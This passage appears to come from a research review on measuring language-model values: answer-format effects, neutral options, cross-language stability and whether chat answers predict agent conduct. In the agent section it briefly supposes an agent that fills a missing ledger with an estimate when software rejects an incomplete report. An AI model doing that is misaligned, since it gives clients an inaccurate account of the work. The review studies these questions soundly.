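Minder and colleagues used AIRiskDilemmas to judge whether their training had changed the models' values. They excluded dilemmas that an audit found to be mislabeled, which makes the scores a more trustworthy record of choices in these dilemmas. They also report that the models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky action less often. But the value ratings come from the same set of dilemmas, so the two improvements agree partly because they describe the same decisions. To find out whether the new priorities guide behavior, researchers would have to give the models tasks that don't present a choice between two values.

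## How much changes when the answer format changes?

A model's value score depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows. Some of the variation comes from details such as the order of the options, and averaging over many versions of a question removes most of it. The rest comes from formats that change the task, such as asking for advice instead of a verdict, and averaging doesn't remove it.

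### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose among four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test on language models had pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, all 10 models they tested gave many answers that the test doesn't allow, and four gave only such answers. In a sample of these answers, 63 percent argued for both sides.

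Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions across ten versions of the opening question, which asked, for example, for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write longer texts, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition, so one of the formats probably pushes answers in one direction whatever the topic.

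### Three assumptions behind value surveys

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that researchers make when they use surveys to decide which culture a model's values resemble:

- stability: the result doesn't depend on irrelevant details of the survey
- extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others
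- steerability: a prompt can make a model answer as people from a particular culture do

To test stability, one study gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. It reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

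The models also judged pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Rating each letter separately instead of comparing the two had an effect of at most 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of up to 0.77. Khan and colleagues treat both as changes that shouldn't matter, but writing out reasons first may change how a model reaches its decision.

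The test of extrapolability is less convincing. The models answered a 24-question survey in the role of people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. But the human data gave a similar result, so the problem may lie in the dimensions. Agreement was also bound to improve as the researchers added dimensions, because each partial set came closer to the full set.

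In the steerability test, the models answered as people from 15 countries. Their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimize the prompts on human answers reduced the ratio to 1.9. Part of the remaining gap is probably because national averages fall between the points of a scale, while a model has to pick one point.

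### Surface effects and how to remove them

A model may answer "no" to "Do you approve?" because it objects to the action, because it favors the word "no", or because it favors whichever option comes second. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences by varying each one independently, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers from ten recent models. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to matched "approve" and "oppose" questions conflicted by 0.91 out of a possible 1. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of that 0.91, and a bias toward the last option accounted for the other 0.21.

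The usual check is to ask the question both ways and compare the answers, but this can also miss a bias. GPT-5.6 Luna passed that check with a conflict of only 0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, Luna still had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict.

Huang could still measure the models' judgments despite these biases. Each model ranked the dilemmas in much the same order whether it gave numerical ratings, answered balanced yes-or-no questions or made decisions in free text. The typical correlation between ratings and free text was 0.87. This is the best evidence that researchers can remove the effects of format, although the free-text version still described two courses of action and asked for a decision. The models also ranked the dilemmas similarly to one another, so the agreement between formats may mainly reflect what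 the models have in common.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found in *STONIC* that option order had a significant effect in all 18 model configurations that passed their data checks. Some configurations favored the first option and others the second, by up to 16 percentage points. Presenting the options in both orders cancels any simple preference for a position, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that this is now standard practice.

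Repeating an identical prompt helps much less, because every repetition has the same wording and order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from one repetition to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Averaging over different wordings can also show whether two formats measure the same thing. Suppose a single wording has a reliability of 0.50 in each format, and the errors from different wordings are unrelated. A researcher can then calculate the expected correlation between the formats by combining the standard formula for the reliability of an average with Spearman's formula.

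| Wordings averaged in each format | Both formats measure the same attribute | The formats measure attributes that correlate at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

If the correlation keeps rising toward 1 as the researcher adds wordings, the disagreement came from how the questions were worded. If it levels off near 0.50, the formats measure different things.

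Even a score averaged over many phrasings may predict badly for an individual user, who phrases a question in only one way. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched political questions that used the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2 percent for closed models. Framing affected open answers as well as multiple-choice ones. An average over both vocabularies describes a neutral position that users of either one may never encounter.

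### When a new format changes the task

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared surface changes with changes of task on the same material. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models decide who was to blame.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
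|---|---|
| None (the same question again) | 8% |
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 8% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 23% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 23% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question again. Removing the instructions changed them by far the most, because the models then mostly offered support and practical advice instead of judging. They blamed the narrator in 9 percent of cases, down from 38 percent, and gave no verdict in 21 percent. Some of the changed verdicts may be errors, since another model had to translate the advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed only 66 percent of the time. But a large part of the difference is probably real, and a firm that wants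 to know how its chatbot treats people who describe a quarrel would learn little from the forced verdicts.

To isolate the effect of format, Chetvergov and colleagues presented models with the same 5,144 situations in three ways. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and answered freely. In the typical configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time. The ranking of the ten Schwartz values correlated at 0.73 between ratings and choices, but at only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The 0.43 figure may be too low, because the software that inferred values from the free answers found none in almost half of them.

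In the same data, Didenko and colleagues also found that a standard values questionnaire, which doesn't mention these situations, correlated at only 0.04 with the free answers. The drop from 0.43 to 0.04 suggests that replacing concrete situations with abstract statements loses more information than replacing free answers with ratings.

Moving from abstract to concrete questions can shift many models' value priorities in the same direction. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to concrete value conflicts. Tradition and benevolence gained priority in all ten models, and conformity lost priority in nine. The shifts may depend on which conflicts the researchers wrote.

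Political questions give a similar result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, but their votes agreed most with centrist parties. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict the direction of its votes: the correlation was −0.25, though with only eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.55. The answer scale also changed from four points to yes or no, and two models voted no on at least 83 percent of the proposals, whichever side had made them.

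For someone choosing between models, the order of the models matters more than a shift they all share. Didenko and colleagues found that 20 models kept much the same order across different roles and topics, even when scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. But they used only two-option questions, so they didn't test a change of format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared closed, rating-scale and open answers, and often found that rankings reversed between them. It covered only three small models, though, and the order of so few can easily change by chance. Contreras provides stronger evidence from 25 models, whose rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios.

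### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also reexamined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in that analysis. It favored some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when they added a midpoint.

The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has a slight preference that appears only when it must choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates between lives, so their experiment doesn't show how strong the original preferences were. "No preference" is also the answer most people would approve of, and GPT-4o may give it whether or not it treats the countries equally elsewhere. A researcher could test this by asking GPT-4o, in separate conversations, which of two equally effective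 aid programs in different countries to fund. If the forced ranking predicted those recommendations, the preference would matter despite the neutral answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied neutrality in 24 models, using the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues. Each model stated which of two values should generally take priority, and also chose between actions in the dilemmas. In some versions, the model could answer that the options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The researchers discarded these neutral answers and ranked the values using the remaining answers.

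| Where the model could be neutral | Correlation between stated ranking and ranking from dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when stating priorities | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

A correlation can rise in this way without any change in the model. Suppose a researcher asks a model to make 30 pairwise comparisons among four values. The model has a clear preference in 10 of them. In the other 20 it has almost none, and when forced to choose, it tends to pick the warmer-sounding word.

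| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Wins in 10 clear comparisons | Wins in 20 weak comparisons | Win rate in all 30 | Win rate in clear comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 8 | 6 | 47% | 80% |
| Privacy | 2 | 6 | 10 | 53% | 60% |
| Care | 3 | 4 | 15 | 63% | 40% |
| Creativity | 4 | 2 | 9 | 37% | 20% |

With all 30 comparisons, care comes first and honesty third. The rank correlation is

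*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values. Honesty and care are each two places off, so *ρ* = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. If the model can answer "it depends" in the weak comparisons, only the clear ones count, and the correlation is 1. The model's preferences and its choices in the dilemmas are the same in both calculations.

The improvement is useful if the weak answers were noise, though the clear preferences may be ones that nearly all models share. Discarding neutral answers also leaves less data, since the models were neutral in at least 48 percent of their stated comparisons. A model that was neutral in 95 percent of its 1,200 answers would leave 60, or between seven and eight for each value.

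Neutral answers in the dilemmas cause a bigger problem. Some models gave them almost every time, and the few remaining choices may come mainly from dilemmas where one side has much more at stake. In that case, the ranking reflects those stakes more than the model's priorities. Neither a correlation near zero nor one of 0.7 is enough to show whether stated priorities guide conduct. Because the three versions give such different results, researchers should register their plans in advance, as Khan and colleagues advise.

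### Is a neutral answer informative?

Röttger and colleagues defend neutrality as a legitimate position. They argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, its forced choice is a poor basis for conclusions about its opinions. On this view, the neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues discarded were some of their most useful data. Mahajan and colleagues themselves recommend that future work include neutral answers in the analysis.

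The defense is plausible, and researchers can test it. A model that answers "it depends" when asked about honesty and loyalty should give different advice as the stakes change. In the job-reference dilemma, it should recommend candor more often for a prospective accountant than for a florist. A model that ranks honesty first should change its advice less. If neutral answers predicted this difference, they would have predictive validity of their own. Otherwise, the models may have learned to avoid controversial questions.

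Some evidence suggests that indecision is predictable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the same dilemmas up to 15 times and measured how much each model's verdicts varied. Rewriting the story changed the verdict more often in dilemmas with more variable verdicts, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. They measured indecision by repetition rather than by offering a neutral option, but the result suggests that researchers should record how strong a preference is as well as which option wins.

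A model may also stay neutral because it would choose neither option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a way of reframing the problem to 307 two-option dilemmas. People chose one of the additions about 60 percent of the time. Fifteen models did so 41 percent of the time when people had written the additions and 82 percent when GPT-5 had, although the two sets covered different dilemmas. Offering only two options hides this preference for an alternative, but how strong the preference appears depends on who writes the alternatives.

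The best format for the criterion depends on what the user wants to forecast. A chatbot advising someone about a friend's reference can say "it depends" or suggest a compromise, so a test of its advice should allow both and count how often they occur. Software that must approve or reject expense claims can do neither, so a forced choice is the more realistic test.

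## Do measured values hold across languages?

A model's moral judgments stay recognizable when the language changes, but its average scores often shift, sometimes enough to change how models rank. No published study seems to have used a value score from one language to predict behavior in another.

People who say that a model values honesty rarely mean that it does so only in English. Changing the language is a demanding test because the situation can stay the same while almost everything else in the prompt changes. If a bookkeeping client writes in Spanish instead of English, the same ledger is missing, but every word of the instructions is different, the model has learned Spanish from different texts, and it may treat the language as a clue to who the client is.

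### When the same score means the same thing

An instrument has measurement invariance if respondents who have the same level of an attribute get the same expected score in every group or language. Suppose that in each language

*expected score = a + b × value*

Measurement invariance then requires the same *a* and the same *b* in every language. Imagine that a model admits that the ledger is missing in 70 percent of jobs in both English and Spanish, but scores 3.9 on the English honesty questionnaire and 3.5 on the Spanish one. The translator may have turned "I would never lie" into a phrase closer to "under no circumstances whatsoever", which lowers every model's score by 0.4 points. In that case, only *a* has changed. The model is just as honest in Spanish, and the Spanish questionnaire still ranks models correctly. A change in *b* is more serious. If the Spanish wording is so obvious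 that every model gives the top rating, *b* is zero and the score can't distinguish between models.

The word "yes" can break measurement invariance because its meaning after a negative question differs between languages. A Japanese speaker who answers "yes" to a neutral question such as "Do you not agree?" confirms that she does not agree. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and compared the opening "yes" or "no" with the sentence that followed. Under a fixed scoring rule, the two conflicted in 3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31 percent of replies to negative ones. The sentences still expressed nearly the same judgments as replies in which the models could answer freely, so a researcher who counted only the yeses would have wrongly reported a change in values.

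Questionnaires for people often fail this requirement too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites evidence that value scores from the World Values Survey aren't comparable across many countries, while the short Portrait Values Questionnaire does better. Didenko and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Strict invariance is necessary to compare a model's average in English with its average in Spanish, but not to rank models within one language.

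### How far moral judgments shift

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with downloadable weights in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models reasoned step by step in each language and then gave a moral verdict, usually on whether an action was permissible. Two of the four problem sets were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated these into the other languages. On the English problems, a model's verdicts in Spanish, Russian or Chinese differed from its English ones in 18 to 21 percent of cases. For comparison, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 8 percent of verdicts changed when they simply repeated a question, though they used other models and dilemmas.

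The fourth set, UniMoral, needed no translation, because people had written and judged its dilemmas in each language. The table shows how well the models' choices matched the majority human choice, as an F1 score where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language | Agreement with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

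Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the answers explains the advantage of English. But the size of the gap doesn't measure a shift in values. If the right answers are evenly split between two options, guessing scores about 0.50 and always picking the same option scores 0.33. A Hindi score of 0.32 therefore suggests many models failed at the task, perhaps by giving answers the software couldn't read, as happened with the Hindi answer in one published example. The results on the Chinese problems are also hard to interpret, because the highest score in any language was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

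The researchers also tested whether the models' choices followed the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. Those people had completed a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Four of the 30 possible associations (five values in six languages) were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. Care did not predict the models' choices in any language, and fairness predicted them in opposite directions in English and Spanish. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could easily have missed weak associations, and people's values predict even their own choices only weakly or moderately. Still, the results give little reason to think that a model addressed in Hindi takes on the values of Hindi speakers.

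### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a model judges a Chinese dilemma differently from its English translation, it may have understood the story differently or reasoned about it differently. Most studies can't separate these explanations because they change the language of the story and the language of the reasoning together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) changed them separately. Nine models judged each dilemma in all four combinations of story and written reasoning in English or Chinese. The dilemmas were 847 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The study measured how much each change affected the share of narrators that a model blamed.

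| Change | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

The language of the reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two effects in both collections, but the effects overlap. Of the Reddit verdicts that differed between the all-English and all-Chinese versions, half also changed when only one language was switched, regardless of which one. Most models became more lenient when both languages were Chinese.

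The two-thirds figure describes averages, and the pattern for individual verdicts is different. In seven of the nine models, changing the story's language reversed more verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas than changing the reasoning's language did. Both results can hold because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose switching the reasoning to Chinese makes 10 verdicts in 100 more lenient and three harsher, while switching the story makes eight more lenient and five harsher. Each change reverses 13 verdicts, but the first moves the average by seven points and the second by three. A user with a single dilemma is therefore about as likely to have the verdict reversed by one change as by the other.

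The models' priorities changed less than their severity. Li, Kang and De Bie estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and authority pushed each model toward blame. The order of these weights correlated at 0.88 on average across the four combinations. In the earlier formula, this pattern looks more like a change in *a* than in *b*. The correlation is weaker evidence that each model keeps its own priorities, because different models may rank the considerations in much the same order.

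The experiment also changed more than the language of the reasoning, because the instructions used to get Chinese reasoning, such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", assign an identity as well. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English reasoning, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the models that complied well, the language of the reasoning still had 1.6 times as large an effect on the Chinese dilemmas as the language of the story.

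### Recognizing the same model in another language

Most other studies compare a model's score in one language with the same score in another. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues gave ten models a values questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 or more. But as with the translated choices in *Utility Engineering*, a model's English scores might match a different model's Chinese scores almost as well.

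Huang, Lu and Cai tested whether a model's moral judgments are closer to its own in another language or to another model's in the same language. When models chose between two written verdicts, one model's judgments in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, and two models' judgments in one language at 0.81. A model's judgments of stories in German, for example, are therefore a slightly better guide to its judgments in Korean than another model's Korean judgments are. The researchers then removed the judgments that all models shared in each language, leaving only what was distinctive about each model. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match to a model's remaining profile was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance.

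The number fell to 15 of 48 when the models answered in a free sentence. A model usually gave the same verdict every time it answered this way, which may have hidden small differences between models. The distinctive part of a model's judgments is much harder to detect in this format, which is closer to ordinary conversation.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with seven questionnaires and nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. A program trained to identify the models from their English answers recognized them from their Chinese answers up to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. The program also used which questions each model left unanswered. Recognizing a model is easier than measuring its values, though, because a habit of refusing certain questions is enough to identify it.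 Shao and colleagues say researchers still need to establish when such profiles predict conduct and whether they do so across languages.

Political scores are less stable. For *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. In both Spanish and French, four or five of the ten pairs of models were in the opposite order from English. Random reordering would reverse five on average, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the others. However, several models had nearly equal scores, so the number of reversals overstates the instability. On the economic scale in Spanish, all four reversals involved Mistral Large, which went from the least left-wing of the five models to the most. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study by Weeber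 and colleagues that used statements from voting-advice websites and found very few differences across five European languages.

### From scores to decisions

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) comes closest to a behavioral test. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B completed questionnaires in English and Chinese about the stigma of mental illness. They then did two separate tasks in both languages, flagging conversations that stigmatize someone with mental health problems and judging the severity of depression in social media posts.

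On nearly all the questionnaires, both models' answers showed more stigma in Chinese. GPT-4o flagged 43 percent of the stigmatizing conversations in Chinese, down from 47 percent, and Qwen3 flagged 44 percent, down from 55 percent. Both also underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. The scores and the decisions therefore shifted as one would expect if the language changed the models' attitudes.

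The sizes of the shifts fit that explanation less well. GPT-4o's questionnaire scores rose more than Qwen3's on five of the seven measures, yet its ability to find stigmatizing conversations fell much less. Two models are too few to show whether larger shifts in scores go with larger shifts in behavior, but these results don't suggest that they do. Xu and Hu also didn't use a score from one language to predict decisions in the other. Both models may simply have been worse at spotting subtle insults in translated conversations.

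### Four explanations and how to separate them

A score that changes with the language has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Explanation | What a researcher should find |
|---|---|
| The model has no stable value | Rewording a question in one language changes the score about as much as changing the language |
| The model adapts to the presumed user | Telling the model in English where the user lives produces the same shift as switching languages |
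| The translation is poor | A new translation, or questions that native speakers wrote, removes the shift |
| The model is less able in that language | The model also makes more mistakes about the facts of the same story, and the shift shrinks in more capable models |

Poor translation is the easiest explanation to test, and it accounts for only part of the shifts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the Political Compass Test with software. Twelve of the 13 clearest differences between languages remained, although a few smaller ones changed considerably. Li, Kang and De Bie repeated their experiment with Google Translate and again found that the language of the reasoning had about twice the effect. Farid and colleagues checked their translations partly with software that compares the meanings of sentences. This is a weaker check because a translation can keep a story's topic while changing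 "should" to "must".

Weaker ability is a good explanation for some languages. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values varied by 26 percentage points between languages. More detailed instructions tended to narrow such gaps, as one would expect if models had partly misunderstood the task. In Farid and colleagues' study, larger Qwen models improved most in Arabic and Hindi, but larger Gemma models did not. Weaker ability is a less convincing explanation for the leniency in Chinese, because Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was among the most sensitive to the language of its reasoning and is unlikely to have trouble with Chinese.

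Researchers disagree most about whether models adapt to the values of users who speak each language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers put more emphasis on relationships with others in Chinese and on independence in English, as surveys of people in the two cultures would suggest. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that this difference shows adaptation. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) also treats differences between languages as adaptation, but a difference alone can't show that a model has moved toward its users' values. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models answer as average people from 20 countries in 20 languages, and the answers stayed close to the middle whatever the country.

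If a model does adapt its answers to the language, the change may be intended rather than a fault. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 54 percent of medical professionals wanted answers to stay the same across languages, and most of the others preferred adaptation. A model could also express the same value differently, for example by admitting the missing ledger bluntly in German and more tactfully in Japanese. A criterion that counted only blunt admissions would wrongly rate the model as less honest in Japanese.

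The idea that models have no stable values fits the moral judgments worst, since Huang, Lu and Cai could recognize most models across languages. Testing whether the models' conduct is equally stable requires a different experiment. A researcher could give many models the honesty questionnaire in English and Hindi, have them do the bookkeeping job in both languages, and check afterward that they had noticed the missing file. If the English score predicted disclosure in Hindi as well as the Hindi score did, the measured value would hold across these two languages. If each score predicted disclosure only in its own language, a buyer would have to test every language separately. If disclosure in English predicted disclosure in Hindi but neither score predicted disclosure in either language, the models' conduct would be consistent and the questionnaire would be a poor measure of it.

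## Do values measured in chat predict what agents do?

In the most direct comparison so far, models' answers to multiple-choice questions poorly predicted the values they showed when carrying out the same tasks as agents. A model's answers predicted its own behavior barely better than they predicted other models' behavior. The comparison covers only four models, but other experiments also show that an agent's behavior depends heavily on factors that chat questions leave out, such as the software around the model and the work of other agents.

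### What changes when a model works as an agent

An agent is a model running in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent preparing a client's accounts might list the files in a folder, open them, run a calculation, hit an error and try again before writing a report.

A dilemma makes the choice explicit by describing both courses of action, whereas the agent in the bookkeeping job first has to notice that a ledger is missing. Feedback can also change what the agent does. If the accounting program rejects an incomplete report, the agent may fill the gap with an estimate, even though it would have advised a user against doing so. Long tasks add to the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

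The harness and the tools also determine what an agent sees and can do. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate ordinary software interfaces. When given no values to follow, the agents leaned toward cheaper products and treated star ratings and bestseller badges as reasons to buy. The study describes this as frugality and conformity. The same behavior could also mean that the agents used whatever information the page displayed most clearly.

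Finally, working through tools gives an agent more ways to fail by accident, and such failures can look like choices.

### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 394 small simulated systems, each with its own data and tools, and 4,335 tasks for agents to carry out in them. Every task sets two values against each other. The values come from 28 psychological inventories, including Schwartz's. Language models drafted 5,120 tasks, and psychologists reviewed them all and removed 785. The instructions read like ordinary work orders and don't name either value.

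Each task comes with two sample solutions, one for each value, divided into checkpoints. A language model turned the checkpoints into scoring questions with weights from 1 to 5. It then read the full record of what each agent did and answered every question with 0, 1 or 2. An agent's adherence to a value in one task is

*adherence = 10 × Σwy / (2Σw)*

where *w* is a question's weight and *y* its score. Suppose that two questions measure honesty in the bookkeeping job: whether the agent checked which file was missing (weight 1) and whether it told the client (weight 3). An agent that checked thoroughly but only hinted at the gap would score 2 and 1, which gives 10 × 5/8, or 6.25. The value with the higher adherence wins the task, and the wins determine a ranking, much as in the Elo ratings of Chiu and colleagues.

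The judge had to give more weight to tool use and its results than to the agent's written reasoning. The scores are therefore closer to conduct than any questionnaire is, but they still depend on which actions the task writers counted as expressing a value. The 14 models tested included DeepSeek V3.2, which was the judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the tasks.

### The same tasks as multiple-choice questions

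Dong and colleagues also turned tasks into multiple-choice questions, each giving the task, its background and a set of behaviors that favored different values. Four models answered the questions and did the tasks as agents. The published rankings cover two inventories. One covers five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. The other has six scales concerning the need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. The table shows how well each model's rankings from the questions agree with its rankings as an agent.

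| Model | Rank correlation, moral foundations | Rank correlation, need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.10 | 0.37 |

The average is 0.20 when each model's multiple-choice ranking is compared with its own agent ranking and 0.16 when it is compared with the other models' agent rankings, so measuring the particular model added almost nothing. The same value ranked first in both formats in one of the eight comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two matches.

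Each ranking contains so few values that the individual figures are very uncertain. The average of 0.20 is weak evidence of any relationship, because the average of eight comparisons between unrelated rankings would typically fall within about 0.17 of zero. Noise in the agent rankings could also hide a relationship. But a model's agent rankings on these two inventories correlated across harnesses at 0.49 on average, in a test of three models, two of them also in the table. The agents' priorities were therefore stable enough for a good measure to predict them better than the multiple-choice questions did.

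The agent has tools, and it also has to discover the possible behaviors, which the multiple-choice version lists. In multiple choice, all four models ranked a preference for order and structure first on the closure scales, but only DeepSeek did so as an agent.

### What the non-identity theorem establishes

Dong and colleagues support the distinction between model values and agent values with a theorem. Let *ν*(chat) and *ν*(agent) be the probability distributions of the evidence about a model's values that chat and agent work produce. A scoring rule assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and the model's value profile is the list of its average scores under every possible rule. The theorem is

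*chat profile = agent profile if and only if ν(chat) = ν(agent)*

The proof uses a rule that gives 1 when a certain event occurs, such as the disclosure of a missing file, and 0 otherwise. The average score under this rule is the probability of the event. If the averages agree for every such rule, then each event has the same probability in both settings, so the distributions are the same. Conversely, identical distributions give identical averages.

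The theorem therefore states when the two profiles would be identical, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show they always differ. It also has little bearing on prediction. Suppose every model discloses the missing file exactly ten percentage points less often as an agent than in a chat about the same case. Every model's profiles would then differ, but the chat results would still perfectly predict how often each agent discloses the file.

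### Agents with similar priorities

All 14 models had broadly similar priorities as agents. Of the six traits in the HEXACO personality inventory, conscientiousness ranked first in nine models, and honesty-humility ranked in the bottom two in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it ranked second. A forecaster who knew nothing about a new model could therefore guess that honesty-humility would lose most of its conflicts with other traits, and be right almost every time. The low ranking doesn't mean that the agents lied, because the scale also covers modesty and indifference to wealth, and tasks written as work orders clearly favor careful work.

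Such similarity makes it harder to predict how models differ, since it shrinks any correlation across them. But the models still differed widely on single values. In Dong and colleagues' results, adherence to authority ranged from 2.09 for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.80 for Grok 4.20. Dong and colleagues point out that the models' average adherence to the moral foundations ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27, but averages are bound to be close when the tasks set values against each other, because an agent that scores higher on one value will tend to score lower on another. Huang and colleagues found almost no differences between models' choices in advice dilemmas, so there may be more differences for value scores to predict in agent tasks.

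### Changing the harness

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of the harness by running each of three models in a minimal loop called ReAct and in two or three of Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 26 percent of cases, a value's adherence score varied by more than two points between harnesses. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.1 in ReAct to 8.5 in Codex. Codex also lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3, but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.2 to 7.7.

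Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. But they compare shifts in single values with differences between models' overall averages, and differences between averages are naturally smaller. The published rankings allow a fairer comparison, in which each combination of model and harness counts as one agent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of agents.

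| Pair of agents | Moral foundations | Need for closure | Cultural dimensions | Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different harnesses | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Different models, same harness | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Different models, different harnesses | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

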